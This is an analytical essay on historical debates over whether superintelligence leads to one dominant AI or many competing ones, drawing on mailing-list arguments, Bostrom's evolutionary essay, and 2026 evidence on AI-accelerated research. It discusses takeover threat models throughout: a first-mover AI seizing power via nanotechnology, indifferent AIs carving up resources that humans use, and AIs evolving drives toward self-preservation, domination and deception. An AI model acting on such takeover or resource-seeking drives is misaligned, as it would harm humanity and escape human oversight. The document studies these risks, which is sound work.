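Yudkowsky gave up the Sysop scenario because he could not explain it to a substantial minority of people, including some senior Extropians, who kept imagining a tribal chief handing out favours. He did not say that he had found a mistake in it. He thought that a nonhuman mind with no wish to interfere could be as safe to live with as a law of physics. Gordon Worley had suggested a version called Unix Reality, in which the same protections held but no conscious mind enforced them. Yudkowsky considered it less plausible than the Sysop, though less likely to frighten people. He had withdrawn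 only a name and an illustration, so a critic could still fairly say that he expected one superintelligence to end up in control.

Brian Atkins, the institute's main funder, told SL4 that the institute was trying to build a seed mind with a low risk of being unFriendly, not a Sysop, and that the mind would decide what it became. He added that if it stayed Friendly, it would not choose to become something not worth the risks. Jeff Bone, another SL4 member, called this a tautology. It does look like one, since a mind that made such a choice would not count as Friendly, and the definition does not make a real machine any safer.

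Leitl put the complaint another way in 2002, when he said that anyone who builds a machine to make a decision has also made a decision. Yudkowsky agreed, but denied that his own preferences would have undue influence on the result. He said that his team was building a seed AI that "must, if necessary, be able to serve as a singleton", whether or not it ever did so. This is a sensible design standard, since an AI that people could trust with complete control could presumably be trusted with less. But meeting that standard does not reduce the risk from an AI that somebody else builds.

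### Whether perfect enforcement is evil

In the same exchange, Leitl said he cared less about what rules a Sysop would follow than about how it would enforce them. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", even if the rules were good. He thought a moral consensus was useful because it could adapt, and that absolute enforcement would prevent this.

Yudkowsky compared a Sysop's rules to the laws of physics, which are also absolute and which nobody can vote against, and asked whether those laws were "intrinsically evil". He then gave a better example, slavery. Existing laws against it work imperfectly and rely on the threat of punishment, while a Sysop could make it physically impossible. He did not see why this would be worse. But he objected to a machine that altered people's plans before they could act on them, which he called "entirely evil".

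He also denied that the rules would be fixed. The AI was supposed to learn how people arrive at moral judgements and improve them, rather than just copy the judgements they held at the time. If Leitl had a good argument against absolute enforcement, a Friendly AI should be able to recognise that and act accordingly.

Slavery also illustrates Leitl's worry. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped. Many of those people stayed free because others broke the law and got away with it. If a machine had enforced that law perfectly, nobody could have sheltered them. Imperfect enforcement protects people who are right to break a bad law, as well as criminals. Yudkowsky's answer works only if the machine recognises bad rules at least as reliably as the people who would have broken them.

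Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours. When one country among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave or copy what works elsewhere, and its neighbours may overtake it or intervene. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies within its borders, which would let people leave a bad society but would not protect them from the singleton.

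Leitl thought a singleton would take a lot of choice out of the world. Yudkowsky replied that physics and society already left him far fewer choices than he would have under a Friendly one. He warned that if more than one agent had complete control over matter, people might need such harsh rules to protect themselves that they would end up less free. Objections to domination by a benevolent master also apply to a machine that rules well, regardless of how many superintelligences anyone expects.

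### Several AIs that check each other

In May 2004 Mark Waser suggested on SL4 that there should be several Friendly AIs. One of them might change its goals in a way that looked like an improvement, and discover only in some very strange situation that the change was catastrophic. Three others that had not made the change could then outvote it and persuade it to undo the change.

Yudkowsky answered by posting part of a letter he had written a year earlier to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. He asked Drexler to imagine a society that sends urgent messages by runner. Runners sometimes collapse, so people learn never to rely on just one. Then runners appear who can merge into one, with two hearts, two sets of knees and so on. People may still insist on separate runners, but the merged one is more reliable.

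Some made-up figures show why. Suppose a runner has three vital parts and each has a 10% chance of failing. A single runner gets through with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. With two separate runners, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.271 × 0.271 ≈ 92.7%

In the merged runner, a part fails only if both copies of it do, which has a probability of 0.01. The chance of arriving is

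0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 97.0%

Anything that stops the merged runner would also have stopped both separate runners. Yudkowsky concluded that people think of using many minds because they cannot build one big human.

Waser had already said that a single AI divided into sufficiently separate parts should count as several AIs. The two men were partly arguing about words here, since both wanted backups. Neither arrangement helps if every copy has the same defect. If three AIs each have an independent 10% chance of making a particular mistake, a majority will make it only 2.8% of the time. If the mistake would come from a design they share, there is a 10% chance that all three will make it, and a vote won't catch it. Waser's plan would therefore work best if different teams designed the AIs in different ways, but each team would then have to solve the problem of Friendliness for itself.

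The letter also contains a better argument against relying on there being many AIs. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips and another only staples, and they are about equally strong. They may decide that fighting is wasteful and divide the solar system between them. Humans get nothing from the bargain, because both AIs do better by splitting whatever humans are using. Yudkowsky thought that people overlook this because evolution gave them a sense of fairness, which they tend to extend to others beyond the original bargain. The two AIs would have no such sense. He concluded that the problem of getting AIs to value people is much the same "whether N=1000 or N=1".

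He was right that many indifferent machines would not protect anyone. But the number of superintelligences matters if some are Friendly. A Friendly AI as strong as the others could insist on a share for humans when they divided up the solar system, whereas a lone paperclip maker would have nobody to bargain with. How much good one Friendly AI could do among many depends on whether it can hold off the hostile ones.

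### The first-mover argument

Yudkowsky (2007) took up this question in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He thought that the outcome would probably depend on the first AI to reach some critical level of ability. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Somewhere around or above the human level, an AI's intelligence can jump sharply.
2. The first AI to make the jump has time to act before any other catches up.
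3. It can turn its intelligence into physical power quickly.
4. With that power it can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, or keep hostile AIs from doing so if it is Friendly.

If all four are true, somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once, but has to do so before any careless project succeeds.

For the first premise, he compared humans with chimpanzees. The biological difference is tiny, yet humans ended up with all the technology. The example is better evidence for a sharp jump than for a single winner, because humans pulled ahead as a species but have fought each other throughout their history. An AI design might also pull ahead as many rival copies and variants. No one knows where the next threshold is. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says that crossing it might take a model three or four times larger,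 or a new architecture and another decade.

The second premise requires only a short lead. If an AI could disable its rivals within hours of acquiring nanotechnology, a one-day lead could be enough.

For the third premise, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to predict how proteins fold, ordered custom-made proteins from a laboratory, and used them to begin building molecular machines. He thought this might take about a week. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein shape prediction in 2020, and no such machines followed. But AlphaFold was a specialised program not designed to build them, and Yudkowsky had said that a superintelligence would probably find a better way. The premise therefore remains hard to test.

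A Friendly AI would have to do more than a hostile one to satisfy the fourth premise. Yudkowsky noted in the same chapter that weapons have usually been ahead of defences, and that there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. If this is also true of superintelligences, a Friendly AI has to prevent anyone from ever building a hostile one, rather than wait for one to appear and then defend people against it. A first mover that succeeded would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or very close to one.

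Yudkowsky also described worlds in which the premises fail. Perhaps a majority of Friendly AIs could restrain a few hostile ones, or a single Friendly AI could hold off any number of them with the help of human institutions. In the worst case, any hostile AI could destroy humanity and no Friendly AI could stop people from building more. He compared this last case to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of clubs turns up.

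A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether there would be one superintelligence or many. Suppose people build ten AIs, each with an independent 90% chance of being Friendly.

| What a good outcome requires | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one of the ten is Friendly | Almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten are Friendly | 99.8% |
| The first one is Friendly | 90% |
| All ten are Friendly | 35% |

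The same ten AIs are nearly harmless in the first scenario and more likely than not to be fatal in the last, so expecting many superintelligences is not by itself a reason for hope or despair. The figures also assume that the AIs fail independently, but ten companies using the same methods might all make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps the most likely case, though he refused to give a narrow estimate. He preferred to prepare for a first mover because a plan designed for slow growth would fail disastrously if one emerged. He thought that if the jumps never came, people could still switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier work would help them.

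### Hanson's tool company

Hanson attacked the first two premises in late 2008, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to make tools that help it make better tools. UberTool would keep the best ones to itself until it was productive enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

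The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would be, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This should have been an ideal test of the UberTool plan, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial insight, but good tools also depend on thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

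If intelligence works like this, a small team with a clever idea will not get far ahead of everyone else, because it will need other people's improvements and they will copy its own. According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead tends to be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy from each other, share technical standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life because information had come to leak much more easily.

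Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. His most important addition was recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He thought this helped explain why humans took over the world with their brains but Engelbart did not take it over with the computer mouse he invented. The mouse made some tasks easier, but it did not make him more intelligent. An AI that improved its own reasoning could immediately use the improvement to look for the next one.

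Hanson's example is only one failure, by a team whose programmers thought at human speed, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a self-improving AI would need little from outside. Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's use of the word "friendliness", as though the worry was simply that one competitor might dominate. He replied that a mind could be far more powerful than all the others and still be Friendly, as long as it did not kill people or order them about.

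### What a six-month lead is worth

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how fast everyone is improving. If two projects double their capability at the same regular rate, the leader's advantage is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the leading system and its nearest rival both doubled in capability every month, a six-month lead would make the leader 2⁶, or 64, times as capable, which might be enough to overpower the rival. If they doubled every two years, the same lead would make it only 2^¼, or about 1.19, times as capable.

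Leaks can greatly reduce the leader's advantage. If the follower in the fast race can copy everything the leader knew two months ago, the lead is only two months and the advantage is 2², or 4 times. The leader might also have to overcome every other project and government combined, not just the runner-up.

If both projects keep doubling their capability at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, however fast that rate is. After a year, both projects in the fast race are 4,096 times more capable than before, and the leader is still 64 times as capable as the follower. The ratio grows only if the leader improves at a faster rate. The leader could do so because it has more money or computers, but in the first-mover argument it does so because a more capable AI improves itself faster.

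Suppose that two projects double their capability every six months and one is six months ahead, so it is twice as capable. When the leader's AI becomes good enough to help with research, the leader starts doubling every three months. The follower reaches the same level six months later. By then the leader has grown fourfold and the follower twofold, so the leader is four times as capable. After that, both double every three months, so the ratio stays at four.

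For the gap to keep widening, the speed must keep increasing. Yudkowsky's calculation from the 1990s had this property, because each doubling took half as long as the one before. In a smooth version of it, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. If a follower is on the same path six months behind, the leader's advantage grows like this:

| Leader's time left | Leader's advantage |
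|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 7 times |
| 1 week | 27 times |
| 1 day | About 180 times |

Until quite late, this looks like an ordinary close race. Nothing real becomes infinite. If both AIs eventually reach the same physical limit, the follower will catch up six months after the leader gets there, unless the leader has used those months to stop it.

The dispute depends largely on how much more capable an AI becomes by using its existing abilities to improve itself, and whether these gains stay high. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and presented them as open questions.

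### The frontier in 2026

AI companies have produced some evidence on the size of the lead and the speed of improvement. The newsletter *Understanding AI* compared models by the length of the programming tasks they could complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that took people three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do tasks that took people 12 hours. This was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months older.

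The best figure therefore doubled about every three months over that half-year. At that rate, a company six months behind would manage tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. The lead had also passed from one company to another, which counts against the idea that an early leader must stay ahead. But these figures cover only public releases, and companies may have better models in private. A close race also doesn't refute the first-mover argument if the decisive jump is still to come, as the last table shows.

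METR, the independent group that produced the task-length estimates, has since spent 11 weeks studying the speed of improvement at Anthropic, including about 15 interviews with staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

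This is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected. It is weaker evidence that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, because METR studied only Anthropic. If its rivals have sped up just as much, no company's lead has grown. The estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. This might mean that Anthropic was pulling away, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two other explanations that METR offered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

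A single doubling of speed is also only one step, and whether others follow depends on how much AI has to help to produce it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, tried to estimate this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so she estimates that algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double progress overall.

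Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then increase by

2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra thought the process could compound extremely fast, because better AI would speed up the researchers again.

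Her arithmetic also shows why a leader might not easily pull far ahead of its rivals. In her model, doubling the rate of progress takes about ten times as much research labour, because experiments still need computers. A rival with weaker AI but many more computers might keep up for some time.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered METR's findings strong evidence that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Better AI had produced more research labour than he expected, and that labour had roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of computing power. This rules out the strictest version of the view that computing power is a bottleneck, though it could still become one later. Experts had disagreed about continued acceleration before METR's report appeared.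 Toner, Beers and colleagues recorded in *When AI Builds AI* that some saw automated research as the start of a rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software.

Even a runaway might not produce a single winner, since several companies could go through it in the same month. The most direct evidence on whether they will stay that close may be Anthropic's decision to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that its rivals would catch up faster if they knew more, which supports Hanson's view that leaks keep competitors close. But the redactions also show that a leading company is trying to stop leaks. If companies succeed in this while AI does more of their research, the gaps between them could widen as Yudkowsky feared.

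Outsiders might not notice in time. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### How many powers could become one

A close race to superintelligence would not settle how many powers there will be in the long run. Bostrom defined the singleton hypothesis as the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, meaning a single authority at the top, and he thought it more likely true than not. One reason was that a project might gain a decisive lead. The other, which does not involve a race, was that people have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, a trend he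 thought pointed towards a singleton.

Rival superintelligences might have stronger reasons than nations to continue the trend, because war between them would be very destructive and they might be better at checking whether the others kept an agreement. The paperclip and staple makers could bind themselves to a treaty and become one power without either destroying the other. Bostrom also saw opposing forces, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder.

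The historical trend he cites is less clear than it looks. International organisations have multiplied, but so have the states that belong to them. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. If superintelligences do not unite, they may go on competing for resources, which could change what they value.

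## Competition and selection among many superintelligences

Natural selection can change the values of a population even if no member changes its own. If some superintelligences leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals, the values of the prolific ones become more common. Leitl thought this would continue after the Singularity much as it had before. If he was right, making the first superintelligence friendly would have little lasting effect, because its rivals and descendants would still compete, and the winners might be those that devoted the fewest resources to kindness.

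### Leitl's virtual ecology

In July 1998 Leitl told the Extropians list that virtual species might produce a new generation every microsecond and rebuild the material world around them in minutes or hours. Humanity, he wrote, would not have "the ghost of a chance to adapt". At best people would see a cataclysm under way, and at worst they would already be extinct. He did not claim to know what the new creatures would be like, but suggested that tiny self-copying machines might beat anything more complicated, or that there might be individuals the size of stars.

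Yudkowsky, who still believed that all superintelligences would come to share the same goals, doubted that evolution could continue inside a mind intelligent enough to overrule it. Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was intelligent too, and asked whether he controlled the bacteria, dust mites and cockroaches around him. Humankind had not turned into "homogenous monocultured Eliezers set into nice rows", and Leitl saw no reason why a virtual ecology should. If somebody did build such a monoculture, he argued, one part of one copy might "grow frisky" and spread quickly through the rest. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison was unfair, because he had far too little computing power to simulate evolution on Earth, while a superintelligence would presumably understand its own equivalent of dust mites.

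### Errors inside a single vast mind

Yudkowsky then restated the brush-fire argument in his own terms. Every computer makes some errors, if only because of meteor strikes. In a large enough computer, performing say 10³⁰ operations a second, errors alone will eventually produce a "voracious subprocess", a stray program that consumes the resources of the rest. A mind running on it therefore needs internal defences, but errors can damage those too. The whole system ends up resembling Tierra, an experiment from around 1990 in which the biologist Tom Ray let short programs copy themselves imperfectly inside a computer. Parasites soon appeared, programs that were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead.

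Yudkowsky replied that the most complex attack that errors can produce grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so the necessary defence grows only as the logarithm too. He gave no derivation, but it is easy to supply one. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits, so chance needs about 2ⁿ tries to hit on a particular program of that length. With *N* tries, the longest particular program that chance is likely to produce has about

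log₂ *N* bits

For 10³⁰ tries this is 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, and for 10⁶⁰ tries it is 200 bits. A mind that grew 10³⁰ times larger would therefore have to guard against accidents only twice as complex. Time also makes little difference, since a billion years of errors adds only 30 bits to what one year can produce.

The number of accidents grows in proportion to computing power, and only one has to get through. But a few extra checks can offset this growth. If each independent check misses one error in a thousand, ten more checks offset a 10³⁰-fold increase in errors.

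The argument is weaker once a subprocess starts copying itself. The logarithm applies when the whole program has to appear at once by chance, but selection keeps partial successes. Chance alone would need about 10³⁰ tries to find a program of 100 bits. Suppose that each correct bit makes the program slightly better at copying itself, that errors change one random bit at a time, and that only the helpful changes survive. Starting with half the bits wrong, selection finds the whole program after about 450 tries on average. Real programs seldom improve so smoothly, but the defence has to catch the first crude copier before selection can improve it. Tierra's parasites also succeeded by being simpler than their hosts, so an attacker's complexity is a poor measure of the damage it can do.

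Yudkowsky also excluded deliberate attacks, "in which I do not believe", from his claim. He lost his reason for ignoring them when he stopped believing that superintelligences would share the same goals. An intelligent attacker does not depend on chance, and the logarithm does not limit what it can devise. His reply is a fair reason to think that one careful mind could control its own errors, but it does not show that a mind could withstand attacks from others.

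### One winner, then many descendants

In September 2000 Molloy suggested keeping evolving AIs friendly by terminating the unfriendly ones and breeding from the rest. Leitl answered that nobody can always work out in advance what a program will do. Leitl also argued that people would use any useful AI in large numbers for a long time, and that sooner or later it would either reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into something dangerous.

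Three weeks later he added that breeding would matter only until one AI began to improve itself. That AI would wipe out all its competitors, and "only then it radiates", meaning that it would diversify, the way one ancestral species gives rise to many. Leitl told Molloy that a close second would win nothing, and asked him why the winner should remain friendly.

Leitl had thus accepted much of the first-mover argument. Yudkowsky noticed this with some irritation, since he remembered Leitl pouring "buckets of objections" over him for making it. But Yudkowsky asked why the winner would ever diversify. He thought diversifying would not help it be friendly, survive, be happy or maximise anything in itself or in the outside world. In his view, a superintelligence would do it only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce at the expense of its own welfare.

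Leitl replied that diversification needs no such drive, because anything that copies itself imperfectly while resources are limited is subject to Darwinian selection. He argued that a Sysop spreading through space would either have to stop at a certain size, which would limit its influence, or make a distant clone of itself, which would create a population. A few days later he wrote that to escape selection permanently, a mind would have to know in detail what made every member of the population succeed, and adjust faster than the population could adapt. He thought this amounted to omniscience, omnipresence and omnipotence. A less powerful mind might manage it in a small region of the universe, but only until a more powerful one arrived.

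He was right that selection can happen without anyone wanting it, but his argument depends on the copies being imperfect. Yudkowsky had already told Damien Broderick that perfect error-checking did not look difficult for a superintelligence willing to devote enough computing power to it. Its distant parts could run identical algorithms, so they would disagree only about "the third decimal place", which they could settle by compromise or by flipping a coin. He compared the result to a multicellular organism that could not get cancer.

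Ordinary engineering supports him where the damage is random. Programmers attach a short fingerprint to a file and recompute it after copying. If the fingerprint has 256 bits, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing the check. A mind that copies itself this reliably does not need to be omniscient to avoid selection among its copies, because the copies are identical. But two identical minds in different solar systems will learn different things, and if they keep redesigning themselves they may not stay identical.

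### Metzger and the conditions for selection

The argument resumed on SL4 in January 2004, when Yudkowsky said that Darwinian dynamics were unlikely to apply to superintelligences. Perry Metzger, another contributor, compared this to trying to get rid of gravitation. He thought selection would occur as long as resources were limited and competing actors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky answered with a longer list of requirements, and Metzger replied to each.

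| What selection requires besides limited resources, according to Yudkowsky | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan, yet they evolve. Death will remain frequent anyway, especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones. |
| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all produces different types. |
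| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough at the start, and different experiences may supply it. |
| Substantial variation in reproductive success | Slight advantages have large effects in the long run, like compound interest. |
| A correlation between the characteristics and reproductive success | This will matter less when entities design their descendants. |
| Many generations | People have transformed animals in about six to twelve generations, as in Russian experiments on domestication. |

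Metzger's best point is the one about compound interest. His answer about correlation is his weakest, because selection cannot spread a characteristic that has no connection with how many copies a mind leaves. If minds design their descendants, their choices may matter far more than selection. This was Yudkowsky's view, and he called intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process". Metzger accepted that intelligence would guide much of the change, but thought competition would limit what the designers could choose. The Russian experiments fit both positions, since foxes became tame in a few generations, but only because the experimenters deliberately bred from the tamest.

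Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), which opens with Metzger's remark about gravitation. He complained that it did not say *how much* selection there would be, and turned to an equation that George Price had contributed to evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. It is zero if all the competitors are alike, no matter how fiercely they compete, and tiny if they differ only slightly. If a nanodevice normally takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and a lucky error cuts this to 999.99999 seconds, the faster device has hardly any advantage.

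The equation also requires offspring to resemble their parents. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If great-great-grandchildren barely resemble their ancestors, selection cannot accumulate for more than about four generations. DNA copies itself with roughly one error per hundred million letters, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage stays intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread. Yudkowsky thought engineers could stop nanodevices from evolving by encrypting their instructions, so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole set.

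*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* concludes that selection can produce complex adaptations only if every condition holds through many repetitions. This is convincing, but friendly minds could lose even if nothing complex evolves. One reader of the essay gave the example of nanobots with a circuit that limits their copying. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one nanobot, its offspring may overrun everything after a single step of selection. The reader added that a rare type of space coloniser might dominate the frontier in the same way, without becoming any more complex. Among superintelligences, the designers could supply all the differences, and competition would only have to select among them.

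### A future of efficient minds

Bostrom circulated a draft about this kind of selection as early as May 2001. In the finished essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), he argued against the belief that evolution can be relied on to keep producing better forms of life. He described two possible futures, neither of which he predicted, in which minds become more productive but lose everything that makes them worth having.

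In one future, people upload themselves, make many copies and hire specialists to do parts of their thinking. An upload first rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually push them out. Eventually there may be a rich and brilliant civilisation in which nothing is conscious. In the other future, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure, and have no time for friendship, jokes or music.

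Evolution gave people these pleasures, and Bostrom argued that they persist partly because human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas a population of uploads might double in days. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubted this because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its qualities more efficiently.

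### Nine per cent against ten

A small difference in growth is enough to cause the problem. Suppose friendly minds own 99 units of resources and unburdened minds own one. The friendly minds spend some of their income on looking after people, so their holdings grow by 9% a period. The unburdened minds reinvest everything and grow by 10%. After *t* periods, the ratio of friendly to unburdened holdings is

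99 × (1.09 ÷ 1.10)ᵗ

The two groups draw level when this equals 1, which happens after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.09), or about 503 periods.

| Periods | Share held by friendly minds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 250 | 91% |
| 503 | 50% |
| 750 | 9.5% |
| 1,006 | 1% |

Price's equation shows that the unburdened share grows so slowly at first that nobody may worry. It rises from 1% to only about 1.009% in the first period, but by almost a quarter of a percentage point per period near the halfway point. The friendly minds have five centuries before the two sides are level if a period is a year, but less than ten years if it is a week.

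A larger initial majority would not help the burdened minds much. If the unburdened minds began as one part in a million, they would still draw level after about 1,513 periods, only three times as long as before. The logarithm therefore favors the minority here, unlike in Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, where it favored the defender.

In this example, the friendly minds' holdings still grow nearly seven billion billion times by the time the two groups are level. Bostrom distinguished this kind of defeat, in which the losers keep a shrinking fraction of a growing total, from the usual evolutionary kind, in which they run out of resources and die. He thought even the milder kind would be a disaster, because the winners would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

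Exponential growth would eventually need more resources than anyone could reach. Bostrom noted that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an exponentially growing population would need them. Who grows faster may therefore matter less than what happens when resources run out. Three arrangements could keep the friendly minds from losing the competition.

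Secure property would let them keep what they had. Suppose they grow a millionfold, which takes about 160 periods, and then nothing remains to claim. They would still own about 96% of everything, and they would own it permanently if nobody could take anyone else's property. However, property rights would have to hold against very powerful minds, which might steal openly or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Secure property also would not stop the fastest colonisers from claiming whatever has no owner yet.

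Agreed limits could work sooner. If everyone accepted a tax of one-tenth on the growth of the unburdened minds, those minds would grow by 9%, the same as the burdened ones, and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1 indefinitely. Bostrom preferred taxes and subsidies to a ban, because minds that enjoy nothing might still do useful work for minds that can enjoy things. He did not think the market alone would protect worthwhile lives, because a million people may all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each will be tempted to let the others contribute instead.

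Exact copying would work only if all the minds were friendly at the start, because selection would then have no differences to act on and the covariance would be zero. In the example, though, exact copying would also preserve the unburdened 1%. Bostrom expected some people to give up leisure gladly in order to multiply, and saw no ethical way to remove them from the population. He also thought new variants could arise through learning, or when minds recombined their modules. Preventing them all might require a completely static society in which nobody was allowed to experiment.

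Friendly minds could also compete by postponing their good works. If they reinvested almost everything and grew by 9.9% per period, the unburdened minds would need more than 5,000 periods to catch up. Postponement makes sense if the competition has an end, such as when every resource has an owner, but otherwise the good works never begin. Bostrom feared that groups that valued things besides efficiency might cut back on those things as soon as they foresaw defeat, so the damage could come long before the defeat.

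### Why Bostrom turned to a singleton

If one country taxes its fastest-growing minds and its neighbour does not, the neighbour will grow faster, and selection will favour countries that do not tax. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no competitors to overtake it if it put other things ahead of growth.

Bostrom considered what might happen without a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level. Minds worth protecting and other minds might form shifting alliances and fight over resources. If they could inspect each other's motives and commit themselves permanently, some of the minds worth protecting might join the winning side and be safe forever. But Bostrom regarded this as a wasteful way to reach a singleton, since the victorious alliance would itself be one.

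Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that rivals could also create one by treaty, as long as the treaty bound every power able to upset the arrangement. He warned that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Anyone who thinks that more likely than his two futures has good reason to prefer competition.

Bostrom announced the essay on SL4 in the autumn of 2004. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested that inefficiency might not matter, because two civilisations would hardly ever reach superintelligence around the same time. Michael Wilson, another member, replied that the danger was competition within a single civilisation. He thought some competition would remain even if a Sysop stopped minds from harming one another, unless it separated conscious minds from the rest. A Friendly superintelligence in full control would therefore have to decide who could acquire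 resources, as well as prevent violence. But once it had dealt with competition, Wilson saw no need to hurry and nothing wrong with inefficiency.

### Selection among present-day AIs

People already select among AIs by deciding which ones to copy, use and discard. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training one model to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms reproduce. They are especially worried about systems that people train or choose for outperforming others, because one system's loss is then another's gain, which may favour spite and deception.

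Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested selection among AI agents on a small scale. Populations of agents played a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group but individuals can gain by not cooperating. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had earned the most. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. Those based on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those based on Google's Gemini often fell below 60%.

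The same rules of inheritance therefore had different effects on different models, which counts against the idea that selection must always erode cooperation. But each population contained only one kind of model. The friendly minds in the example above lose because they share a world with unburdened ones, so a closer test would mix cooperative and uncooperative models and let the more successful multiply. The models are also two years old, and the penalty for selfishness may be very different in a market than in a game.

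Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has made the stronger claim that natural selection will give AIs drives to preserve themselves, dominate others and accumulate resources. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply, uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Evolution resembles natural selection less as an intelligent agent directs more of it. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's answer to Metzger. It fits present-day AI well, since engineers decide how to train each new model, but it is less reassuring if competition determines which engineers stay in business.

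*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how that could happen without a sudden takeoff or any plot by the machines. Companies that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than companies that let AIs decide, and will eventually lose to them. Much the same pressure applies to governments and culture. Keeping humans involved corresponds to the burden that reduces growth from 10% to 9% in the earlier example. Yudkowsky was right that companies inherit little from their parents, but they can still copy a successful rival's methods.

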